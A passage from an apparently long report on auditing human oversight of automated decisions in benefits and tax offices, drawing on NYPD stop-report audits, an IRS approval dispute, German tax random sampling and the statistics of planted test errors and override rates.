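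Denerstein (2026), in *Monitor's Thirtieth Report*, found no report for 10 of 35 stops (29%) in the third quarter of 2025, down from 47% a year earlier. The sample is small, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. The method also misses every stop where the officer left the camera off.

Many missing reports do not reflect honest disagreement about what counts as a stop, though some could. *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), by ISLG, a research institute at the City University of New York, found that officers had filed no report for 23% of the people they stopped in encounters they themselves had classed as stops. Judges found undocumented stops in only 3% of the encounters that officers had classed as something less than a stop.

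Missing records also make the remaining ones misleading. Denerstein judged 94% of reported stops lawful and warned that underreporting probably affects the accuracy of that rate. For example, if 29% of all stops went unreported and only 70% of the unreported stops were lawful, the overall rate would be 87%.

A benefits office can record judgements more reliably than a police force, because its software can block a decision until the reviewer's judgement is recorded. The office should still compare these records with a separate list, such as the payments and letters sent, to find decisions that staff made outside the system.

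#### What the supervisors' approvals were worth

Supervisors review the stop reports that officers do file, so New York also has a record of approvals. Four groups assessed stops from the third quarter of 2025, and these are the shares they judged unlawful:

| Who assessed them | Stops | Frisks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed monitor | 6% | 18% | 27% |
| NYPD's quality assurance section | 6% | 15% | 18% |
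| Police commands inspecting their own work | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Reviewing supervisors | 1% | 4% | 7% |

Even if every fault the supervisors found was real, they caught at most about one in six of the unlawful stops and about a quarter of the unlawful frisks and searches. These records show who approved each report, but the approval provides almost no evidence that the stop was lawful.

The commands' own inspectors belonged to the same organisation as the supervisors, yet they judged 8% of stops unlawful. The samples may differ, but the faults were evidently visible to people whose task was to look for them. Supervisors who approve reports as part of the daily routine may not be looking for faults, or may not want to accuse an officer they work with.

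The department's quality assurance section didn't audit any stops by one citywide response team between March 2023 and March 2026. Denerstein discovered this while assembling data for the report. Auditors who sample only from the units on last year's list can miss a new unit for years, so they should sample from the complete list of decisions.

### When officers had to show their reasons to a supervisor

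Until March 2013, New York officers recorded stops on a form with short fields and tick boxes. Critics had long said this form couldn't establish whether a stop was legal. A court can't learn what the officer saw from a tick beside a general category. Officers also had to write details in their notebooks, but they didn't have to hand in these notes with the forms, and lawyers suing the city said audits showed that officers often failed to write them.

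On 5 March 2013 the chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their written reasons for stops and give them to a supervisor after each shift. In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo studied about 830,000 stops made before and after the order, between 2008 and 2015, in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops.

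On the day of the order, the share of weapon stops that produced a weapon rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Officers made up to 120 fewer weapon stops a day, but the number that produced a weapon did not measurably change. They seem to have given up the stops least likely to find anything. Mummolo found no sudden rise in homicides, and no evidence that the order closed the racial gaps in how often stops found weapons.

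The order required officers to produce the notes and also led them to expect that someone would read them. Interviews with six officers suggest that the expectation mattered most. One said that supervisors were "trying to find a reason to penalize us". Making fewer stops doesn't explain the result by itself, since officers had also made far fewer stops in 2012 without finding weapons in a larger share of them. Before the order, when supervisors didn't routinely see the notes, the duty to write them had apparently achieved little, and an office that asks for written reasons but never reads them should expect the same.

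One weakness of the study is that the data come from the officers' own forms. Officers could have relabelled failed weapon stops as stops for other crimes. Mummolo tested this and found that recorded stops across all crime categories fell too. The share of non-weapon stops that turned up a weapon also barely changed, whereas relabelled failures would have lowered it. Mummolo concludes that reporting bias is very unlikely to explain the improvement. Still, if some officers had responded to the extra work by not reporting fruitless stops, recorded stops would also have dropped that day. An office that introduces a longer form should therefore check for missing records at the same time.

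The result doesn't transfer directly to a benefits office, because scrutiny pushes people towards whatever choice is safest for them. An officer who feared questions could avoid them by not stopping anyone, which spared many innocent people, but a benefits reviewer with the same fear will usually find it safest to agree with the software. Requiring written reasons could then make the review worse, particularly if reviewers have to explain only their disagreements.

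### A tax approval with the wrong date

Under American tax law, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may not impose a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined it has personally approved it in writing. This approval provides a record of a second person's judgement. The law exempts penalties that a computer calculates automatically, so these may leave no record of any human judgement.

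*LakePoint Land II LLC et al. v. Commissioner* (Weiler, 2023), a US Tax Court opinion, shows how such a record can fail. On 15 July 2016, an IRS agent examining a partnership called LakePoint prepared a sheet listing proposed penalties. The IRS told the court that her supervisor had signed it the next day, and supported this with the supervisor's declaration. On that basis, the court ruled in March 2023 that the IRS had obtained proper approval.

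The agent amended the sheet in February 2017 to add penalties that the agency's lawyers had recommended. The supervisor signed this version on 10 February 2017 but dated it 16 July 2016. Emails between the two women and the date on the computer file showed when she had really signed it. The IRS's lawyers produced the emails on 3 March 2023 but didn't correct the error with the court until 10 April, after the ruling.

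The court withdrew its ruling because it was no longer clear whether the IRS had complied with the law. It also found that the agency's lawyers had acted in bad faith. The Tax Adviser's *IRS sanctioned in penalty case* reports that the court approved monetary sanctions for the lawyers' misconduct and postponed its decision on the IRS's liability until after the trial.

The true date might have been good enough, because the appeals court for that region accepts approval at any time before the IRS formally records the debt, and the IRS argued that the February signature met this test. The false date led to years of argument about the record of an approval that may have been valid. The system should add the date of each approval, and reviewers shouldn't be able to type it in. If someone approved a case earlier on paper, the record should contain both dates and an explanation.

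LakePoint also shows the danger of changing a document around an approval. Several versions of the July sheet existed, with different penalties and signature dates. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, addresses a similar problem in software, where someone may change a program after it has passed a check. Jarmak recommends tying each verdict to the exact version examined and giving any revised version a new identity. If a benefits office did this, a reviewer who approved a repayment demand for £400 would not appear to have approved one for £900 after a colleague edited the letter.

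#### A valid signature without any reasons

The tax cases also show that a supervisor's signature may have to prove very little. Bloomberg Tax's *Supervisory Approval for Substantial Underpayment Penalty Properly Secured* (2025) summarises a case in which the IRS disallowed a $651 million loss and proposed a 20% penalty. The taxpayer argued that the approval was invalid because the supervisor hadn't considered whether the tax position had a reasonable basis, but the Tax Court rejected the argument. In another case, the court held that the IRS had met the requirement because the agent's immediate supervisor signed the approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Tax Court Memorandum Decision Upholds IRS Penalties on Conservation Easement Deduction* (2026).

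This approach has some merit. If judges examined every supervisor's thinking, each penalty could lead to a second trial about the approval, and supervisors would write their reasons with the court in mind. But audits need better records than litigation does, because an agency that keeps only the records this law requires can't find out whether its supervisors examine anything.

### Reasons that the software doesn't offer

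Menus of reasons make records easier to count and compare, but whoever writes the menu decides which reasons people can give. US disability examiners must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when they first decide a Social Security claim. The program takes them through the five steps of the legal test on screens with compulsory fields. It then generates an explanation of the decision, which becomes the agency's official reasoning if the case goes to court.

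Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that this gives the program's designers a power that courts can't see. If the program doesn't allow a lawful line of reasoning, the explanation won't include it. A judge who reads the explanation can't tell whether the examiner considered that reasoning and rejected it or never had the option.

Talbert's main example is version 9.0 of eCAT. The Social Security Administration changed the program, but not the regulation, so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to settle a claim. The example shows that an agency can change what thousands of official explanations contain by changing a program. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency saw this change as preventing a mistake, and preventing common mistakes is a good reason to use a structured form. The example therefore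 doesn't prove that any claimant lost a benefit they deserved.

Removing an option can also affect outcomes. US immigration enforcement used a risk assessment tool that could recommend detention or release. The agency removed the "release" recommendation, and Talbert cites a study estimating that this halved the number of releases. An auditor who read only the later files would find many recommendations against release and might conclude that the people being assessed had become more dangerous.

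Talbert wants agencies to disclose the design features that shape official explanations and to consider public consultation before major changes. An office can take simpler steps immediately. It can keep a dated copy of every version of the form and store the version number with each decision, so an auditor can see which options the reviewer had. It can also end every menu with "none of these" and a text box. If reviewers choose that option in 8% of refusals, the menu probably lacks a common reason. If they never choose it, a manager should check whether they avoid it because it takes longer.

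### When only disagreement needs an explanation

Extra typing affects the decision most when only one answer requires it. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies rules to immigration records and recommends which action staff could consider next, according to a Home Office statement reproduced in a 2024 ICO decision. The aim is to give staff more time for casework by saving them from searching for the next case.

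The campaign group Privacy International has complained to the ICO about the IPIC tool. A supporter of the complaint, quoted in the group's announcement, says that officials sometimes accept its recommendations without giving any reasons, and that Home Office records contain too little detail about its use. This is one side's account, and "sometimes" could mean a few cases or most of them. But if it's correct, an auditor can't distinguish an official who studied a detainee's file and agreed from one who agreed by habit.

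Records like these are to be expected in any system where staff have to explain a rejection but can accept with a click. The extra effort biases decisions by discouraging disagreement, especially when a reviewer has only a mild doubt.

Requiring a reason only for overrides also biases the records. Under the example office's blanket gate, reviewers would explain the 90 errors they corrected and the 97 correct decisions they wrongly overturned, but not the 210 wrong decisions they approved. Those approvals are the cases an auditor most needs to understand.

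There is a reasonable argument for requiring more work from reviewers when they override the software than when they agree with it. When the software is right 97% of the time, a reviewer who departs from it is often wrong, and having to give a reason may stop a careless override. A claimant whose proposed award becomes a refusal also deserves to know why. But the office can protect the claimant by having a second official check the override, without making it more work for the first to disagree.

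How much a reviewer writes should depend on what is at stake in the case. Ending a family's only income would then need a written reason whether or not the reviewer agreed with the software. If the office shows the software's recommendation late in the review, the reviewer can write that reason before seeing it. The reviewer does not yet know whether the decision will be an agreement or an override, so they gain nothing by choosing the easier answer.

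### What the EU's AI Act requires offices to log

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but these mainly record what the system did. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow how the system performs after its release, and monitor its operation.

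Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. For the benefits systems listed in Annex III, this duty starts in December 2027, along with the Act's other high-risk requirements.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifically mentions human reviewers only for remote biometric identification. Logs for those systems must at least include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require a benefits system to log the reviewer's name, initial view or reasons, so an office could meet the logging duties and still be unable to show that its reviewers do more than click to approve. It may have to prove this if a claimant argues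 under the GDPR that the decision was really automated.

Six months is also a short time to keep records of a decision that someone may challenge later. In LakePoint, the evidence of the false date was six years old when the lawyers produced it. An office should keep judgement records at least until the time limits for appeals and for recovering overpayments have passed. The records contain personal data about claimants and staff, so the office also needs to set a date for deleting them.

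### A minimum record

For most offices, a record with five parts would be enough to pass the tests without taking up too much of the review:

| Part | How the office obtains it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| First view | The reviewer chooses "award", "refuse" or "can't tell" before seeing the proposal | Whether the reviewer had an opinion independent of the software |
| Evidence version | The system stores which documents, proposal and form version it displayed | What the reviewer could have known |
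| Final decision | The reviewer approves, changes or rejects the proposal, or asks for more evidence | What the reviewer decided about this version |
| Reason | A menu choice for ordinary cases; the reviewer's own words for high-exposure ones | Why, in a form that someone can check against the file |
| Time and identity | The system records the login and the times of opening, first view and decision | Who decided, when and in what order |

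The first view makes the record much more informative. A reviewer who approves 97% of proposals could be careful or inattentive, but if they first chose "refuse" in 40 cases and then approved an award in all of them, that suggests the software is changing their mind. An auditor can then check whether those changes were justified. A reviewer could still enter first views without thinking, so these are evidence of independence only if they sometimes differ from the proposals and have some connection with the facts.

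To store the evidence version, the system can keep one copy of each document and calculate a short code from its contents that changes if anyone alters the document. The judgement record then needs only the codes. It should also list which documents the reviewer opened, because the reviewer may have looked at only two pages of a 30-page file. Jarmak makes this point about code review, where the record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

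Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry. If a reviewer notices a mistake later, the system can add a timestamped correction and leave the original in place. The system should also compare the final decision with what took effect. Jarmak distinguishes between a review that only records a rejection and a gate that stops the action. A reviewer may reject a benefit cut on Monday, but the payment system may still apply it on Tuesday if nobody has connected it to the review system.

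#### Reasons in the reviewer's own words

A written reason can be short. A reviewer can type "Refused because the March payslip shows £2,140 and the limit is £1,900; no evidence of childcare costs" in well under a minute, and anyone with the file can check it. "All relevant evidence was carefully considered" takes about as long to type but gives an auditor nothing to check. The office can show reviewers good examples and ask them to record the fact that decided the case and the strongest evidence on the other side.

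The software shouldn't draft the reviewer's reason, because the draft would describe why the program reached its proposal, and the reviewer would be approving an explanation as well as a decision. If an office allows drafting, for example to help a reviewer with dyslexia, the record should keep the reviewer's notes and the finished text separately. Managers can search for identical sentences across cases. Some repetition is harmless, since many refusals have the same cause, but the same wording in files with different facts deserves a closer look.

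#### What it costs the example office

A menu-based record might take a reviewer 20 seconds and a full written reason 3 minutes. Both figures are assumptions that an office can check with a stopwatch. At these rates, menu-based records would take 56 hours a month under the blanket gate (10,000 cases), and written reasons would take 100 hours under the risk-triggered gate (2,000 cases). This time comes out of the 500 hours that reviewers have for reading, so they find fewer errors. The last column shows the estimated loss, calculated with Lijo's formula and again assuming that reviewers need an average of 10 minutes to find an error.

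| Gate | What reviewers enter | Hours a month | Average time left per case | Fewer errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | Menu choices on all 10,000 cases | 56 | 2 min 40 s | 8 |
| Blanket | Menu choices on 9,200, written reasons on 800 | 91 | 2 min 27 s | 12 |
| Blanket | Written reasons on all 10,000 | 500 | None | All |
| Risk-triggered | Written reasons on all 2,000 | 100 | 12 min | 14 |
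| Risk-triggered | Menu choices on 1,200, written reasons on 800 | 47 | 13 min 36 s | 6 |

The example office selects the 800 cases by its hard rules for high exposure. Limiting written reasons to these cases roughly halves the work of recording under the risk-triggered gate, and the office still has a proper explanation wherever a mistake would do the most harm.

The table assumes that writing reasons does not help reviewers find errors. If having to name the deciding fact led reviewers to catch 14 errors they would otherwise have missed, full written reasons under the risk-triggered gate would break even. The New York study makes some such effect plausible, provided that somebody reads the reasons. The office could have one person read a few dozen a month, which would take a few hours, and tell reviewers that this happens.

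#### Recording the conditions of the review

An auditor also needs to know the conditions in which reviewers worked. A 40-second approval is normal if the reviewer only had to check a date of birth, but alarming if there was a medical report to read. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for documenting human oversight as a whole, including the task, the staff, their tools and how the organisation arranges the work. An office can complete the template once and update it when something changes, so it adds no time to each case.

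This description also protects reviewers. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. If a record names an official but omits the 3-minute limit, a court or a newspaper may blame that person for a choice the managers made.

Detailed logs can put pressure on staff. Ranking reviewers by speed has the same drawback as hourly approval targets, and if managers reward long reading times, reviewers will leave files open when they aren't reading them. The office should tell staff what it logs, restrict who can see individual reviewers' times, and examine the cases before drawing conclusions from the logged figures.

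## Checking what the gate misses

An office can keep flawless records of what its reviewers did and still not know how many wrong decisions took effect. Errors get past a gate when nobody reviews the case or when a reviewer approves the wrong decision. Under the example office's risk-triggered gate, 120 of the 300 monthly errors are in cases that nobody reviews, and reviewers approve another 45. Under its blanket gate, reviewers check every case but approve 210 errors.

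The office can estimate the errors among unreviewed cases by reviewing a random sample of them in full. It can estimate the errors that reviewers approve by mixing test cases it knows to be wrong in with the real ones, or by asking a second official to review the same cases without seeing the first decision.

### How many unreviewed cases to examine

Suppose the example office examines 2% of its 8,000 unreviewed cases each month, which is 160 cases. Their true error rate is 1.5%, so an average sample contains 2.4 errors. At this size, though, chance plays a large part. The probability that the sample contains no errors at all is

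0.985^160 = 0.09

or 9%. About one month in eleven, the examiners would find nothing wrong although 120 wrong decisions had taken effect.

To see what a clean sample shows, the office can calculate the error rate at which such a sample would turn up only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^160 = 0.05 gives a p of about 1.9%, or roughly 150 wrong decisions a month. Dividing 3 by the number of cases examined gives approximately the same rate.

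The estimate improves as the months add up:

| Period | Cases examined | Errors expected | Errors found, for example | Error rates that fit the result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 160 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.3% to 4.4% |
| 3 months | 480 | 7.2 | 7 | 0.7% to 3.0% |
| 12 months | 1,920 | 28.8 | 29 | 1.1% to 2.2% |

A year of results is enough to judge the trigger. The estimate of unreviewed errors is then between about 84 and 173 a month, so a trigger that selects 180 errors a month captures between 51% and 68% of the total. Both figures are above 40%, the share at which the blanket gate would correct as many errors as the trigger. With only one month of results, the range would be 34% to 87%.

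The number of cases checked matters far more than the percentage. An office with 800 unreviewed cases a month that also checked 2% would look at only 16, and at the same error rate it would find no errors in nearly four months out of five.

An office can also sample harmful decisions more heavily if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 2,000 of the 8,000 unreviewed cases reduce someone's benefit. A simple random sample of 160 cases would include about 40 of these reductions. The office could examine 80 reductions and 80 other cases, so that each sampled reduction represents 25 cases and each of the others represents 75. If examiners found two wrong reductions and one other error, the estimate would be 2 × 25 + 1 × 75 = 125 errors, or 1.6% of the unreviewed cases.

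If a full examination takes 30 minutes, 160 cases a month take 80 hours, nearly a sixth of the reviewers' time. The office can usually do this work after the decisions have taken effect, so the sample delays nobody. When the office asks someone for documents, it should explain that it picked the case at random, because otherwise the request looks like an accusation.

### German income tax: a random sample as a condition of automation

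German tax law requires random checks of tax returns. Since a 2016 reform, tax offices may issue an income tax assessment without an official looking at the return if a risk management system finds nothing that needs checking. The system flags, for example, a type of income the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure far from last year's. Officials normally check only the flagged points. The system must also pick a sufficient number of returns at random, and officials must examine these completely.

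In Baden-Württemberg, 18% of tax returns were processed in 2025 without an official seeing them, according to the finance ministry's reply to a group of state legislators, printed in Hoffmann and Weber's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026). The legislators had asked about the AI behind this figure, but the ministry said its risk system used no AI.

The system's random sample includes returns that it has also flagged for other reasons. To learn what the flags miss, a tax office therefore has to count errors in unflagged points and in unflagged returns separately.

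#### What auditors found in Rhineland-Palatinate

The random sample is useful only if officials examine the whole return. The state's audit office, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, tested this in four tax offices and published the results in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020). Its auditors reviewed 488 assessments from the random sample and found defects in 293 (60%). They could see no difference in depth between these examinations and the ordinary ones, in which officials check only the flagged points.

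A defect could be a legal mistake that affected or might have affected the tax, or a failure to find out the facts, so the 60% is not the share of taxpayers who paid the wrong amount. Officials had made inquiries in only one case in five, although taxpayers now keep most receipts at home and send them only on request. When a claim looked doubtful, officials had skipped even simple checks, such as the distance between home and work.

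The mistakes whose effect the auditors could calculate led to more than €184,000 in undercharged tax and almost €9,000 in overcharged tax. Appeals would have uncovered hardly any of this.

Shallow examination makes a trigger look better than it is. If examiners in the example office found only half of the errors in the random check sample, a true error rate of 1.5% would look like 0.75%. The chance of a clean month would rise from 9% to 30%, and a clean month would be compatible with an error rate of 3.7%. In Germany, shallow examination in one state can also do harm in others, because working groups of the federal and state governments rely mainly on the random cases when they adjust the national risk rules.

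The auditors also found that in almost 40% of the cases they examined, the tax office had not correctly recorded what the taxpayer had declared. The risk system reads these records, so it may have been checking the wrong figures.

The state's tax administration replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them in how to treat the random sample. It said that they were now changing more of the returns in the sample, which it took as a sign of improvement. That is plausible, but more changes could also mean that the returns contained more mistakes. The auditors wanted clearer instructions, since the national guidance only called for a deeper examination. Their list would suit a benefits office too:

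- examine the whole case
- ignore no item because the amount is small
- don't accept a statement just because it sounds credible
- ask for the documents that are needed
- record the facts and the legal reasoning so that someone else can follow them

The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz also wanted a section head to sign off the random cases. The tax administration said this didn't fit the national plan for sign-offs, which would include its own spot checks. The Rechnungshof listed this demand and the one for clearer instructions as unresolved.

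#### From 3% to 2%

Rhineland-Palatinate cut its random sample from 3% of returns to 2%, the rate in the other states, starting with the 2018 tax year. The state makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so if the quota applies to all of them, the sample fell from about 39,000 to 26,000.

Cutting the sample hardly affects the measurement of errors. At an assumed error rate of 5%, the margin of error would grow from 0.22 to 0.26 percentage points. If examiners overlooked half of the errors, the estimate would be 2.5 points too low, whatever the size of the sample. The state would therefore learn more from 5,000 thorough examinations than from 39,000 superficial ones. But the tax administration also wants the sample to deter people from cheating, and the cut matters for deterrence because a taxpayer's chance of selection fell from 1 in 33 to 1 in 50.

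#### Bavaria's replies

Bavaria's audit office, the ORH, has pressed the state's finance ministry about the same weakness for years. According to the ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the auditors reported in 2022 that the risk system still had defects more than ten years after its introduction, and the state parliament asked the government to fix them.

In November 2022 the ministry said it had considered special quality teams for the random cases but decided against them, because no evidence from other states showed that such teams helped. ORH pointed out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had these teams, so the ministry could not expect such evidence. It insisted that officials had to handle the random cases much better and asked the ministry for an alternative.

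The ministry replied in November 2024 that it had discussed the subject in detail at a conference of section heads and in various training courses. By June 2025, ORH considered its concerns largely met. That seems generous, because the training shows only that the ministry tried to improve the examinations. A second examination of the cases would be needed to show that it succeeded, and the ministry reported no such result. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia could have settled the argument about quality teams by having the same auditors re-examine 200 random cases from each state. If 60% of cases in one state and 45% in the other had defects, samples of that size would very probably reveal the difference.

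#### North Rhine-Westphalia's AI module

North Rhine-Westphalia now gives software a larger role in deciding which tax returns no official needs to review. In May 2025 its tax administration became the first in Germany to use its own AI module in assessing income tax, according to Gestaltende Steuerberatung's *Nordrhein-Westfalen weitet Pilotprojekt aus* (2026). The module works alongside the existing risk system. It looks for patterns that indicate a return is easy to follow and needs little checking, and those returns are then processed automatically.

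Haufe's *NRW setzt auf KI in der Steuerveranlagung* (2025) reports that the pilot began with employees' returns in Brühl, Bielefeld-Außenstadt, Hamm and Lübbecke. The finance minister, Marcus Optendrenk, said that people with simple returns would get their assessments sooner and officials would have more time for complex ones. Four more offices joined in October 2025. The state planned to use the module everywhere from spring 2026 and is also developing it for the other German states.

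The expansion seems to have gone ahead. Ground News' *Tax offices in Bonn and the Rhein-Sieg-Kreis* (2026) summarises a newspaper report of 30 March that offices there were using AI for the first time. In April, the state's computing centre for tax and finance invited bids for advice on evaluating AI in use (*RV zur Erbringung von KI- Forschungs- und Beratungsleistungen im Bereich der Einsatzevaluation*, 2026). The contract is for all authorities under the finance ministry, and it is unclear whether it includes the tax module.

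The ministry doesn't appear to have published any results from 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many returns the module clears or how many of those are wrong. Faster assessments wouldn't reveal the error rate, because a module that cleared every return would be the fastest. The ministry could draw one random sample from the returns that only the module clears and another from those that the older rules clear, and have officials fully examine both. About 1,500 returns in each sample would usually be enough to tell an error rate of 3% from one of 1.5%. The existing quality teams could do the work.

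German law restricts the publication of details of the risk system when this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. Publishing error rates for whole groups of returns would hardly help anyone cheat, and it would let taxpayers judge the system without knowing its rules.

### Errors that reviewers saw and approved

The office can plant errors by taking closed cases whose decisions turned out to be wrong, changing the personal details and putting the cases in the reviewers' queue.

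If the example office plants 40 such errors under the risk-triggered gate and reviewers catch 28, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 82%. This result is compatible with the assumed rate of 75%, and the whole interval lies above 50%, the rate below which the blanket gate would correct more errors. If reviewers with 3 minutes per case caught 12 of 40, the interval would run from 18% to 45%. Narrowing the margin to about 10 percentage points either way requires about 80 planted errors, and narrowing it to 5 points requires more than 300.

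The office can also use the detection rate to estimate how many errors are in the cases the trigger selects, since its records show only the 135 that reviewers corrected. Dividing 135 by 70% gives about 193 errors, and the ends of the interval give 165 and 245.

Three mistakes can spoil the test. If the office plants only arithmetic errors, it doesn't learn whether reviewers notice a missing medical report. If it plants too many errors of any kind, reviewers start to expect them. Adding 40 wrong cases to 2,000 raises the share of wrong cases from 9% to about 11%, but adding 400 would raise it to 24%. If every test case is wrong, a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score, so some test cases should be correct.

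#### Blind second reviews

A second review uses real errors, so the office doesn't have to guess what they look like. Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same 400 selected cases. Each finds 27 errors, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer has therefore found 20 of the 27 errors that the first one found, which suggests a detection rate of 74%. The estimated total is

27 × 27 / 20 = 36 errors

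Together the two reviewers found 34 errors, so about two remain. This calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. In practice, both will tend to miss the same difficult errors, such as income that appears nowhere in the file, so the true total is probably higher.

The second reviewer should not see the first decision, because it could influence their own. Someone from another unit is preferable, since New York's police supervisors found far fewer unlawful stops than outside assessors did. Reviewing 400 cases a second time at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, whereas reviewing 40 planted errors takes 10. An office could plant errors every quarter and run a blind second review once a year to check that the planted errors resemble the real ones.

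### Test cases in a live public service

Planting errors means deceiving staff about some of their work and spending public time on claimants who don't exist. In the example office, 40 real people wait while reviewers handle 40 invented cases. Without planted errors, though, reviewers will go on missing an unknown share of wrong refusals, which harms real claimants. Ten hours a quarter is a reasonable amount of time to spend measuring that share, provided the office protects both claimants and staff.

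The first rule is never to put an error into a real person's open claim, because the reviewer might miss it and the office would then have harmed someone on purpose. Even a claim from an invented person can cause trouble if the system pays money into an account, sends a letter to an address where somebody lives, or passes a fraud warning to another agency. Each test case therefore needs a hidden mark that blocks payments, letters and data transfers, and the office should check that the block works before the first test. A named person outside the review team should hold the list of test cases and be able to withdraw one at any time, for example if a reviewer wants to telephone the claimant's employer.

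Closed cases contain personal data, often about health. Changing the name isn't enough if a rare illness and a small town still identify the person. The office should mix details from several cases or invent them, and ask its data protection officer before it starts. It must also remove the test cases from its statistics and from the data used to train the trigger, or the trigger will learn from errors the office made up.

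Staff should know that some cases are tests, though not which ones. This may make reviewers more careful, but they will be just as careful with real claims, so the measured rate stays valid as long as the tests continue. Soon after each round, the office should show reviewers what they missed.

An agency shouldn't rank reviewers by how many planted errors they catch. If five reviewers split 40 planted errors evenly, each gets eight, and a reviewer who normally catches 70% will catch four or fewer about one time in five by chance. An agreement with staff representatives could limit the use of individual results to training and extreme cases.

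Some services shouldn't use live tests. If staff who handle reports of child abuse know that some reports are invented, one of them may mistake a strange but genuine report for a test. An agency like this can test its reviewers on closed cases in a separate exercise. Reviewers will know it's a test and probably read more carefully, so the agency should treat the result as the best they can do rather than as their normal performance.

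### Reading override rates and review times

Offices run tests only occasionally, but they can count overrides every day. The count is hard to interpret. *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, 2021) gives an example from Rhineland-Palatinate's tax offices.

German tax officials put taxpayers into one of three risk classes, which influence how closely the office examines the next return. The tax administration introduced the classes in 2010 and 2011, when its software couldn't yet analyse business accounts. Officials estimate the risk themselves and decide how to weigh factors such as late payment, so similar taxpayers can end up in different classes. When the system flags a risk, the official is supposed to reconsider the class. Of 1,906 assessments where this check was due, officials changed the class in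 102, or 5.4%.

The tax administration thought this natural, because a taxpayer who is trustworthy one year is usually trustworthy the next. The auditors noted that officials didn't have to record a check that led to no change, so nobody could tell whether they had made it. The 5.4% could therefore reflect either consistent taxpayers or skipped checks. The administration objected that recording these checks would mean considerable extra work. The auditors disagreed and suggested looking into a simple electronic confirmation, which would at least show which checks were missing. In Bavaria, ORH wanted the ministry to stop using the classes until it had shown that they were worth their cost. By late 2024 the ministry had approval to compare two of the classes and was finding out whether it could do so.

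#### What zero overrides can mean

A low override rate is more suspicious when the reviewer should have met more errors. In the example office, a reviewer at the blanket gate overrides about 1.9% of proposals, counting both corrections and wrongful reversals. The chance that such a reviewer overrides none of 100 proposals is 0.981^100, or about 15%, so that result is unremarkable. Under the risk-triggered gate, the expected rate is 7.65% and the chance of no overrides in 100 proposals is roughly 1 in 3,000, which makes the same result a clear warning.

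A falling override rate is a warning sign, but it can also mean that the software has improved. If an office replaces its model and overrides fall from 8% to 2%, it can't tell from the rate whether the proposals have got better or the reviewers have stopped reading them. It has to examine some of the approved cases to find out.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that agencies do this routinely by randomly auditing how officials respond to AI recommendations. The audits would look for officials who approve recommendations faster than they could check them. Agencies would also monitor override rates, and Caputo would treat never overriding the system, or seeming to do so at random, as evidence of missing oversight. The audits are a good idea because they detect habitual approval before a claimant has to prove it in court. But an agency that treats a lack of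 overrides as evidence without doing the arithmetic above will accuse careful officials who have simply had a run of correct recommendations.

Review speed is easier to interpret if the office knows what the reviewer had to read. At 250 words a minute, a medical report of 1,600 words takes more than 6 minutes, so someone who approves the case after 50 seconds can't have read it. They may not have needed to, for example if the claim failed because the applicant lived in another district. The office should therefore compare the review time with the length of the document that decides the case, not of the whole file.

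No single sign is enough, but some combinations are hard to explain away:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would make it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides in several hundred cases | The software is nearly always right | A second reviewer finds errors among the approved cases |
| Approvals too fast for reading | One field settled the case | The log shows that the reviewer never opened the deciding document |
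| The same time for short and long files | The long files contain routine attachments | The reviewer misses planted errors that are in the long files |
| Overrides that follow no pattern | The reviewer knows things that the file doesn't show | The reviewer rejects correct test cases as often as wrong ones |

Suppose two reviewers both override 2% of proposals. One takes 11 minutes for a typical case, nearly always opens the payslips and catches six of eight planted errors. The other takes 50 seconds, opens the payslips in one case out of five and catches one of eight. A reviewer with a true detection rate of 70% would catch one or fewer only about once in 800 tests. Eight cases are too few to rank ordinary reviewers, but together with the short review times and unopened payslips, they are enough reason for the manager to talk to the second reviewer. The manager should first ask how many cases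 the reviewer has to finish in a day.

### When to tighten, loosen or move the gate

An office should decide which results will change the gate before it sees them. Otherwise, a manager who wants to save money can call a bad quarter bad luck, and one who fears a scandal can call a good quarter too short. These limits would suit the example office under its risk-triggered gate:

| Result | Change |
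|---|---|
| Examiners find 12 or more errors in a quarter's 480 unreviewed cases | Tighten: improve the trigger or lower its cut-off, and add reviewer hours |
| Examiners find one unreviewed error that did very serious harm | Search for similar cases at once; tighten with a hard rule if there are more |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 20 of 40 planted errors | Give reviewers more time or better files; add no cases until they do better in a new test |
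| For a year, a group of selected cases has no higher error rate than the unreviewed cases, and no unusual exposure | Loosen: release the group from review, but include it in the random sample |
| In one group, reviewers reverse more correct decisions than they correct errors | Have a second official confirm each override; if that fails, loosen the gate for this group |
| More than half of the errors found arise at an earlier step, such as data entry | Move the gate, or add a check, at that step |
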